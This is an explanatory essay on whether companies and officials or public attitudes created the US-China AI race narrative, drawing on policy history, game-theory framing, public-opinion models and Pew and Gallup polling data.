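# Public opinion and the US-China AI race: who drives the story of a race

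## What the AI race story claims, and how its sources can be tested

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence, and many American politicians, company leaders and commentators say the two countries are in a race. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal. Politicians in both parties use this language. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to outrace China by keeping regulation light, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

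The race narrative here means the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the loser will suffer lasting harm. "Advanced AI" often means artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. People disagree about where the narrative comes from. Companies and officials may have created it, a public that already distrusted China may have wanted it, or the rivalry between two large states may explain what both leaders and the public believe. Ordinary people may also have had little influence at first and gained some as they began to pay attention to AI.

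### Competition, policy and narrative

AI developers clearly compete with each other. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. But developers also compete within their own countries. Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Chinese developers as competing mainly with each other, for customers at home and for survival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of the race narrative who holds that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

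Government policy is a separate matter. It includes export controls (US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China), military spending on AI, and preemption, a federal law or order that overrides the states' own AI laws. Officials who believe in a race do not always act as one would expect. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But loosening the controls may be consistent with racing, depending on what winning means. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined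 winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China is a way of racing. If the prize is AGI, selling them helps China compete, which is a reason to restrict sales.

The narrative is a set of claims about the competition, and a person can accept that the competition exists while doubting those claims, as Graylin does. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) assessed the risks of the narrative separately from those of an actual race. But the two can reinforce each other, so a narrative that was false at first could later become true. Arbel and Tokson argue that heavy investment by one country looks like hostile intent to the other, which then invests in turn, so talk of a race may help bring one about.

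### Four claims

The AI race story consists of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: there is a finish line, China is racing toward it, the winner will keep a lasting advantage, and caution in the US means losing the race.

A race, unlike ordinary rivalry, has an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", because no level of GDP counts as winning. They think the best candidate for a finish line in AI is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. On this view, AGI matters because it would provide such a lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no equivalent of the space race's Moon landing, and that the United States could end the contest only by conquering or permanently disabling China. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI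 Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races, including one to bring AI into the economy, one to shape the technology that other countries use, and a "race to the bottom".

Whether China is racing depends on which of these races is meant. Its government plainly wants to lead in AI, but the evidence that it is racing to build AGI is much weaker. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American competitors. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". This does not rule out a secret programme, since the public record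 would look much the same if there were one.

The main argument that the winner keeps a lasting advantage is that AI could speed up AI research. If each system helps to build a better one, a lead of a few months might compound until nobody can close it. The evidence against this is how fast ideas have spread. R1 arrived four months after o1, and Graylin adds that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have held for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-printing machines, but those depend on factories and on know-how that engineers cannot learn from a paper. The o1 case is limited evidence, because o1 was matched while people still did most of the research, and believers in a lasting lead are thinking of a time when people no longer do.

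The last claim matters most in domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that the state should minimize rules that slow its own developers because outrunning the adversary comes before everything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

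Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument because they think racing is dangerous for the winner too and makes the rival more likely to race. Graylin instead sees part of the competition as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice even if China does not race, but in a stag hunt it is better only if China is likely to race, so China's intentions become decisive. This may be why, as Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis observes, advocates of racing commonly assert that China would race whatever the United States did.

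Americans who tell pollsters that their country should lead in AI are not endorsing any of the four claims, and may simply like their country to be good at things.

### Elites, cues and two kinds of "bottom-up"

Elites are the officials, legislators, company leaders, investors, think-tank experts and prominent journalists who have unusual influence over policy or debate. An elite-driven narrative is one that began with them. Either the public then adopted their message, which should show up in polls, or leaders made policy without persuading the public, in which case opinion need not have changed.

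Persuasion often works through elite cues, which are statements by trusted leaders or parties that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. Few voters have studied chip exports, but many know whether they trust Donald Trump. The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people who follow politics closely receive many messages and reject those that conflict with their existing beliefs, while people who pay little attention receive few messages but accept more of what they hear. Most people answer survey questions using whatever considerations come to mind rather than a settled opinion, and recent considerations come to mind most easily. Zaller later concluded that he had overstated the power of elites and that the public can keep its own sense of what matters.

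Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, as opposed to what they think about it. For example, someone may firmly oppose selling chips to China but never let that affect their vote.

"Bottom-up" means that something originates in attitudes the public holds independently of elites, and that leaders then respond to those attitudes. In debates about AI, the term covers two opposing claims. One is that the public demanded the race because Americans feared or disliked China, and that politicians gave them one. The other is that the public resists the race, and that voters worried about safety, jobs or a nearby data centre push leaders to slow down. Evidence of resistance doesn't show that the public ever demanded a race. If anything, it suggests the public didn't, although people could have wanted a race at first and turned against it later. A town that blocks a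 data centre is therefore an example of bottom-up influence on AI policy, but it doesn't explain where the race narrative came from.

### Three tests

One way to test where the race story comes from is to check whether public opinion or the message came first. If companies and officials were already talking about a race when most people had no view of AI, the public is very unlikely to have explicitly demanded that message. But dates alone can't show who drove the story. Distrust of China could be older than any interest in AI, and a politician may choose a message because she expects voters to like it, before any pollster has asked them. An event such as the release of R1 can also move leaders and the public in the same week. The test also needs separate measures of public and elite opinion. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed using the way people frame AI in public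 language as a measure of both, but a change in that measure would not show whose opinion had changed.

**Do messages change opinion in experiments?** Researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups, show one a message about the race and the other something neutral or nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. If 48% of those who read the message favour faster development, against 40% of the rest, researchers can attribute the eight-point difference to the message, give or take sampling error, because chance decided who read it. Such a result proves that a message can change opinions. It is harder to know whether the message did so outside the experiment, where people hear rival messages, forget, or never listen. A null result is also ambiguous, because respondents who have heard about the race for years may have little left to learn from one more paragraph.

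**Does policy follow opinion when the public and elites disagree?** Testing this requires cases where a majority of the public wants one thing and influential people want another. When they agree, the policy would be the same whichever group officials followed. But elites seldom agree with one another. On export controls, Transformer contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for tighter rules, with Nvidia, which calls the controls misguided. Whatever the government decides, some elites will get what they want, so the test needs a named group with a known position. It also needs some evidence that officials knew what the public wanted.

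None of the tests is enough by itself. An experiment can show large effects for a message that hardly anyone heard outside it, and a policy that most people now oppose may have had majority support when officials adopted it.

### How a poll can give three pictures of one public

All three tests rely on surveys, which ask about AI in different ways. The simplest way is to have people rate one goal. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), for example, respondents rate how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, from "extremely" to "not at all". Pew asks separately which country is ahead. That question measures what people believe, but not what they want done about it. Rating one goal doesn't require respondents to weigh it against others, so someone can call a lead important and then say the same of safety, cheap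 electricity and good schools.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two goals, such as safety or a lead over China. This shows which goal they put first, but it assumes that the goals conflict, and many people may think they don't. To measure salience, pollsters ask respondents to name the single most important issue facing the country, often without offering a list.

Take an invented country with 1,000 adults, all of whom answer all three questions and none of whom changes her mind in between.

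| Group | Adults | Is a lead in AI important? | Safety or a lead over China? | Name AI as the top issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the lead above all | 250 | Yes | Lead | 10 |
| Want both | 450 | Yes | Safety | 0 |
| Do not care about a lead | 200 | No | Safety | 20 |
| No opinion | 100 | Not sure | Not sure | 0 |

A newspaper could write three different accurate stories, depending on which question it used. The first question shows that 70% of the public wants the country to lead in AI. The second shows that people prefer safety to beating China by 65% to 25%. The third supports a story that hardly anybody cares, since only 3% name AI as the top issue.

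The 450 people who want both produce most of the difference, and they are also the most likely to be moved by a change of wording. If the pollster replaces "a lead over China" with "making sure that China does not control AI", and 200 of them switch, the result is a tie, 45% to 45%, even though nobody's wishes have changed. A leader's speech could have the same effect, so a shift in a forced-choice poll can look like a change of conviction when only what came to mind has changed.

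The last column matters most to a legislator. A legislator who votes to speed up AI goes against 65% of this public but risks few votes, because only 30 people put AI first. Most of those 30, though, belong to the group with no interest in a lead. If 200 people put AI first, in the same proportions, the vote would start to look dangerous, even if the answers to the other two questions stayed the same. These people are also hard to count, because a woman who expects to lose her job to AI may well answer "the economy".

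## The view that companies and officials created the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has made the fullest case that influential Americans created the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors set out the history in *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper dated April 2026. Rendall and colleagues still cited it as unpublished that autumn. One of the co-authors, a journalist, drew on the paper for the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that there was a race.

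In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that there is no sign of the huge state project that some Americans fear. If they are right, something other than Chinese behaviour must explain why so many people in Washington believe in the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors point to the people who keep repeating the story, many of whom wanted something from the government, such as money, contracts, looser rules or restrictions on a competitor.

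Companies and officials could have created the race story without planning it, because each only has to notice that citing China worked for the last one. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### From China's AI plan to the chip controls

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The think tank CSIS and Booz Allen, a defence consultancy that would get plenty of work from a large AI race, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that likened the coming contest to the space race.

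According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman made a similar pitch for OpenAI in private in 2017. He warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If the official was right, this is the clearest case of someone inflating the threat for money, but it rests on one person's judgement of Altman's motives.

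In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, points to the notes he brought with him, which a press photographer captured. They included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone suggested splitting up Facebook. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government and had gone for a well-publicized jog around Tiananmen Square.

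Other companies took up the argument against antitrust law. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security dangers of the antitrust bills then before the House. A group of former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. AGI had little part in these arguments. The companies were defending themselves against regulators, and "China" mostly meant Chinese technology firms.

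The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, made the argument official in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, and closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, which would give AI companies a large customer. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, has told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. When the commission closed, Schmidt and its director continued the work at a privately funded successor, the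 Special Competitive Studies Project.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Companies had less to do with this step than with the others. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that a few people who had overlapped at the think tank CSET and the White House science office did much of the work. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers. Transformer reports no commercial gain for any of the three. Nvidia, which designs the chips, had a great deal to lose. A later licence requirement on its H20 chip left it with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

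The public is very unlikely to have asked for these controls, which came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most Americans had little reason to think about advanced AI. Politicians who use a rivalry to win votes usually talk about it publicly, but the administration made little effort to promote its reasons to voters. In January 2025, Axios reporters recalled that Biden's senior officials had brought every background conversation back to beating China, whatever they said in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recounts that the officials also talked to the reporters about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were blunt that China mattered more.

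### From the 2024 essays to the AI Action Plan

After ChatGPT, some of these officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate the world. Two essays from 2024 spread this version of the story. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he also thought the United States could give up part of a comfortable lead to make AI safe, whereas a country that was only just ahead could not risk slowing down.

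In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Under this strategy, a group of democracies would build AI quickly, deny their rivals the best chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from any policy that kept chips from them. In the year the essay appeared, a congressional commission on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

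Meanwhile, investors were using the race to fight regulation. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release, and Transformer calls it the first proposal of its kind in the United States. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to dominate the world.

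The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The administration then invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI would profit from all three. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds similar language in the submissions from Anthropic, which wrote of China's powerful dual-use systems, and Google, which described a "global AI competition".

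The finished Plan, published in July, opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure, pressure on states not to regulate, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. Several of Trump's top AI appointees had worked for or invested in companies that would benefit. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. David Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

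The Plan has a lot in common with OpenAI's submission, but that doesn't prove the submission changed anything. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, before anyone could comment on a plan. He may simply have appointed people who already agreed with him and the companies. The policy would still be elite-driven, but lobbying would have mattered less than his choice of appointees.

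### Interest, sincerity and truth

A company can profit from a claim that is true. A firm that sells flood defences has an interest in warning about floods, and the way to test its warning is to check the river level. Likewise, a list of who gained from the race narrative can't show that the narrative is false, or even that its promoters didn't believe it.

Transformer's article grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, but says the story may misrepresent China whatever their motives. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accept that competition and rivalry between the two countries are inevitable for now. They object to the more specific claim that China is racing to AGI and that the United States must therefore get there first. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Stephen Cave, similarly concedes that the rhetoric partly reflects real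 changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead.

These replies are reasonable, but if motives don't matter, the contracts and donations prove little by themselves, and the case then depends mostly on the claim that China is not racing to AGI. Someone who thinks China is racing, or would start as soon as it could, can accept the whole history and conclude that some people profited from pointing out a real danger.

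Interests could still matter even if everyone were sincere. Analysts hold many honest opinions about China, and those whose opinions are useful to a company or a foundation are more likely to get funding, jobs and invitations to testify. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competition. Officials find it hard to check what AI companies tell them about the frontier of AI because the companies are building it.

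One way to judge whether people mean what they say about the race is to look at what they say when their interests change or when the message hurts them. Zuckerberg does badly on this test, since he began warning about China after his courtship of Beijing had failed and while Congress was threatening his company. Amodei does better. In September 2026 he called on AI developers to slow down, which would presumably cost Anthropic money, and still argued that democracies could slow only as much as their lead over China allowed. But he also wanted to keep that lead as large as possible, and the usual way to do so is through export controls, which Anthropic has an interest in anyway. CSET notes that Schmidt later criticized the United States for focusing too narrowly on AGI, so at least one prominent promoter of the rivalry did not stick to the AGI version of it.

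Anxiety could also explain the race story, even without a profit motive or a Chinese race to AGI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the problem is largely psychological, because anxious people pick out evidence that confirms their fear and treat China's published ambitions as achievements. For example, people take China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, as a sign that it will win. But a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding back Chinese developers, and extra power can't make up for it. If Qian is right, the race narrative would survive without lobbying. However, companies have willingly supplied the evidence that anxious people select.

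### Rivals who use the same argument

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but they draw opposite conclusions about chip exports. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, so he wants tighter export controls. Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", which in practice means selling chips abroad. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's position, while Trump's is closer to Nvidia's.

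Each company's idea of victory involves more business for itself or less for its competitors, which gives some support to the view that interests shaped the story. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the government's aim also changed for commercial reasons, from denying China chips to exporting American chips and models around the world. American technology companies had reached the limit of the profits they could make from hardware controls and had begun to look abroad.

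But the disagreement makes it harder to say that companies used the race narrative to get what they wanted. The narrative persisted when the president changed, but chip policy reversed, so the narrative can't have decided that policy. Sacks, the New America scholar, told Capelouto (2026) in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that "when everything becomes a China national security issue, nothing becomes" one. If anyone can use the race argument for any purpose, it gives no one an advantage over a rival who also uses it.

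The race story may give the companies and officials who use it an advantage over people who don't. Arbel and Tokson report that in 2025 the head of a technology trade association defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China". Anthropic and Nvidia can argue about chips without either questioning whether there is a race. Someone who wants safety rules for their own sake first has to explain why the rules won't help Beijing.

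### Companies or officials?

The view that companies created the race story is best supported by cases where they were resisting regulation. Facebook in 2018, Andreessen Horowitz in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 all used China to argue for fewer rules, which they had obvious reasons to want. Officials and policy experts seem more important in the case of the chip controls. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", similarly find that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the overall narrative because they see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. They report that opponents of the narrative criticise it for, among other things, serving technology firms and defence contractors.

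Officials did not always accept what companies told them. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, Biden rejected the argument that the country needed domestic monopolies to stand up to foreign ones. AI Now cites this as a sign that the government had not fully accepted the race story. It is also often hard to tell who persuaded whom, because a witness who tells senators what they already think may look influential without having changed anyone's mind. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds "AI nationalism" among both company witnesses and senators. At one hearing, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, cautioned the senators against adopting China's regulations.

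Much of this history comes from a single group of authors. Transformer's editor co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, so the article and the paper are not independent. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that concentrates on catastrophic risks and also funds the centre where the journalist works. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, gave $30 million to OpenAI, and has close links with Anthropic. The authors therefore had a reason to criticise Anthropic and the experts behind the chip controls less, but they named them anyway, which counts in their favour. They may have had less reason to be generous to the investors who fight safety rules. AI Now covers the years up to 2023 separately and gives a similar account, but it shares their suspicion of the industry. Most of the individual facts are public statements,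 contracts and donations that anyone can check. The selection of facts is harder to check, because a history of people who promoted the race will naturally leave out those who stood to gain from it and kept quiet.

### What Zaller's model predicts

This view doesn't depend on public opinion, since leaders can make policy without persuading voters. But if elites did persuade people, John Zaller's model predicts which people they would have persuaded.

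In that model, people who follow politics closely are the most likely to hear a message but also the best at spotting a reason to reject it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Attention to politics | Hear the message | Accept it from the other party | Persuaded | Accept it from both parties | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 90% | 20% | 18% | 80% | 72% |
| Some | 50% | 50% | 25% | 80% | 40% |
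| Hardly any | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |

In Zaller's model, the share of people a message persuades is the chance of hearing it multiplied by the chance of accepting it. If the message comes only from the other party, people who follow politics moderately closely are the easiest to persuade. If both parties' leaders send it, people who follow politics closely are persuaded most, because they have no partisan reason to resist. Leading Republicans and Democrats both use the race narrative, so it mostly fits the second case. The model therefore predicts that belief in the race will be most common among people who follow politics closely, and that supporters of the two parties will not differ much unless their leaders do.

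Frontier AI was also an obscure subject for most of this history. If that meant only a tenth as many people heard the message, it would persuade about 7% of the people who follow politics most closely and fewer than 1% of those who hardly follow it, even with both parties behind it. Almost everyone else would have no opinion about a race to AGI, but many would still answer if a pollster asked about one. Someone who has never thought about AI but distrusts China will probably say that America should stay ahead, because the word "China" brings that distrust to mind.

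This makes it hard to use polls to prove that elites persuaded the public. Altman and Schmidt may have had no influence on the early majorities for beating China in AI, since most respondents had never heard them on the subject. The model also takes people's existing loyalties and fears as given. It can explain how a message spreads once leaders send it, but not why they chose that message.

In recent years some companies have tried to reach the public directly. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China. Capelouto notes a WIRED report that another group, backed by technology figures, paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. The funders of these campaigns evidently thought public opinion was worth trying to influence. They could have promised voters cheaper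 medicine or better jobs, and they may have chosen China because they expected the audience to fear it already.

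## The view that public attitudes push leaders towards rivalry

On the bottom-up view, the race narrative comes from attitudes the public already held. Americans distrusted China and wanted their country to come first long before they had heard of AGI, and politicians and companies fitted AI into a story that voters already believed. A senator who wanted a reason to fund AI, or to leave it unregulated, could expect voters to accept competition with China more readily than most other reasons.

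If voters dislike China, either party also risks losing votes by looking softer on it than the other. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026), a memo for Third Way, a centre-left think tank that advises Democrats, is an unusually open example of this concern. It draws on a May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, who trusted Democrats slightly more than Republicans on the economy, tariffs, diplomacy and foreign policy, but trusted Republicans more on China, by four points. Sagatelova and Guha trace the gap to trade deals that both parties had backed but that Republicans, especially Trump, successfully blamed on Democrats. They advise Democrats to be "decisive, clear, and consistently tough on China", especially about jobs. In their focus groups, the most effective messages tied foreign policy to economic security, manufacturing and technological leadership.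 A candidate who took this advice could end up close to the race narrative without being lobbied.

### Where opinions about foreign policy come from

Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom‐Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, argue that people may lack information about foreign affairs but still have principles. In their theory, people form opinions by starting from their core beliefs and looking to each other as well as to politicians. The top-down account instead assumes that people know little about foreign affairs and therefore borrow their opinions from leaders they trust.

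The 2014 war in Gaza shows why Kertzer and Zeitzoff doubted Zaller's older model, in which a message from both parties should persuade supporters of both. The Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas, and leading figures in both parties defended Israel. Most Republicans agreed with this message, but in a Pew poll that Kertzer and Zeitzoff cite, only 29% of Democrats blamed Hamas, while 26% blamed Israel. In a Gallup poll, 47% of Democrats called Israel's actions unjustified and 31% called them justified. Leaders of both parties also use the race narrative, but that doesn't mean voters have accepted it.

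To test the theory, Kertzer and Zeitzoff ran five survey experiments on about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, a summary that Kertzer co-wrote, describes how they worked. Each participant read an invented newspaper article, presented as real, about a policy debate in Washington. One article was about sending more forces to Asia in response to a rising China, and another was about using special forces against terrorists in the Middle East. Within each experiment, everyone read the same article except for two details that the researchers varied at random:

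- The elite cue told readers where politicians stood. In some experiments a veteran member of Congress from one party backed the policy. In others the parties disagreed, or both supported it. A control group read nothing about politicians' positions.
- The social cue told readers that other people taking the survey broadly supported the policy, or that they broadly opposed it. Sometimes these were people with similar political views to the reader's. Again, a control group got no cue.

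The researchers measured participants' own support for the policy. Social cues consistently raised support when participants heard that others were in favour, and lowered it when they heard that others were against. The effects of elite cues varied widely between issues and were weaker among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Overall, peers' opinions were at least as influential as politicians'. But neither cue mattered as much as participants' general views on using force and on how large a part the United States should play in the world.

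This is a problem for the view that leaders alone shape public opinion. If people respond at least as much to what other Americans think as to what leaders say, the public can change its mind without leaders, and a leader's message may fail because people's friends disagree with it.

However, the experiments can't show where the peers got their opinions. Outside a survey, a neighbour who warns about China may be repeating what he heard from a politician on television. Kertzer and Zeitzoff recognize this overlap, so they assigned the two cues separately. Their social cue was a sort of poll result, so a company that publicizes a poll in which most Americans want to beat China is also sending voters a social cue, and the company may have chosen the poll question.

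People's general attitudes are harder to attribute to leaders. In a 2016 paper, Kertzer and four co-authors linked Americans' foreign policy beliefs to the basic values that guide their daily choices. This could explain why people who know little about world politics still have coherent opinions about it. An earlier paper he co-wrote found that people who put more weight on loyalty and authority tend to favour a more militant foreign policy. Such people would probably want America to be strong even if AI companies didn't argue for it. But they can't tell from values like loyalty which country is the rival, so they have to learn that from another source.

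Leaders can still persuade the public. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) found that even opposition experts could shift opinion on some international issues, while on others only messages from a party worked. Kertzer and Tyler Jost found that the public defers heavily to people with military credentials, even on non-military issues. The companies fighting antitrust bills in 2021 had support from people with such credentials, the former defence officials who signed the letter about national security.

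### When Americans turned against China

If talk of an AI race had made Americans dislike China, the dislike should have come after the talk. The years given here come from *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026), which publishes the full series of Pew polls since 2005.

| Spring of | Unfavourable to China, by phone | Unfavourable to China, online |
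|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 29% | |
| 2011 | 36% | |
| 2013 | 51% | |
| 2016 | 55% | |
| 2017 | 47% | |
| 2019 | 60% | |
| 2020 | 66% | 79% |
| 2023 | | 83% |
| 2026 | | 71% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, and Pew Research Center advises caution in comparing them. In spring 2020 it used both survey methods, and the online figure was 13 points higher. Comparing the 60% of 2019 with the 83% of 2023 would therefore exaggerate how much opinion changed.

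Even so, a majority of Americans already had an unfavourable view of China in 2013, four years before the Chinese AI plan that set off American fears of losing a race. In 2017, the year of the plan, their views were milder than in 2016. The steepest rise in unfavourable views came next, from 48% in 2018 to 73% in the summer of 2020 in phone polls. Gallup asks Americans each February to name their country's greatest enemy. In 2020 Russia came first with 23%, so at most 23% named China. A year later 45% did, according to *Growing American Concern About The Middle Kingdom* (2021), a newsletter from the Republican strategist Karl Rove.

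So the decline began before leaders spoke of an AI race, but not before they criticized China. Barack Obama and Mitt Romney both promised to be tough on China in the 2012 presidential campaign, and the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China in Pew's surveys rose from 40% to 51% between the spring before that election and the spring after it. The later fall coincided with Trump's trade war and then with the pandemic. Rove's newsletter attributes the jump in Gallup's figure partly to the pandemic, and notes that Trump and Senate candidates had spent months of 2020 campaigning on the threat from China. As a Republican strategist, Rove has some reason to think that Republican campaigns work, but the timing is consistent with the campaigns having had an effect.

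Democrats turned against China as well, and few of them would have taken their opinions from Trump. Between 2018 and the summer of 2020, the share with a favourable view fell from 40% to 25% among Democrats and from 37% to 15% among Republicans. Democrats may have been reacting to the same events as Republicans, or to critics of China in their own party. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports an experiment in which warnings about China made supporters of both parties more assertive on foreign policy by similar amounts, whoever gave the warning. People who already feared China would probably respond like this, since they wouldn't need a trusted messenger to convince them, but the warnings still changed participants' attitudes.

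The polls therefore support a limited version of the bottom-up view. Companies that began warning of an AI race in 2017 or 2018 addressed an audience already wary of China. They had not created that wariness, though other leaders may have.

### Softer views, louder race talk

Since then, Americans have become less hostile to China. In Pew's surveys, the share with an unfavourable view of China fell 12 points between 2023 and 2026. The share who call China an enemy fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in January 2026, while 60% now call it a competitor. South China Morning Post's *About 40% of Americans see China as top US enemy* reported that 41% named China as the greatest enemy in Gallup's 2024 poll, fewer than the year before. Gallup has since found a further decline.

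In Third Way's survey, 69% of voters wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, more than double the share who said something similar three years earlier. The wording may have raised that figure, because the alternative was "trying to stop China at every turn". But YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May poll of 1,068 adult citizens, found the same tendency with a plainer question. Asked whether the United States should seek a closer or a more distant relationship with China, 35% said closer and 15% more distant. Three years earlier, 33% had wanted more distance, according to YouGov's *How Americans view U.S.-China relations*.

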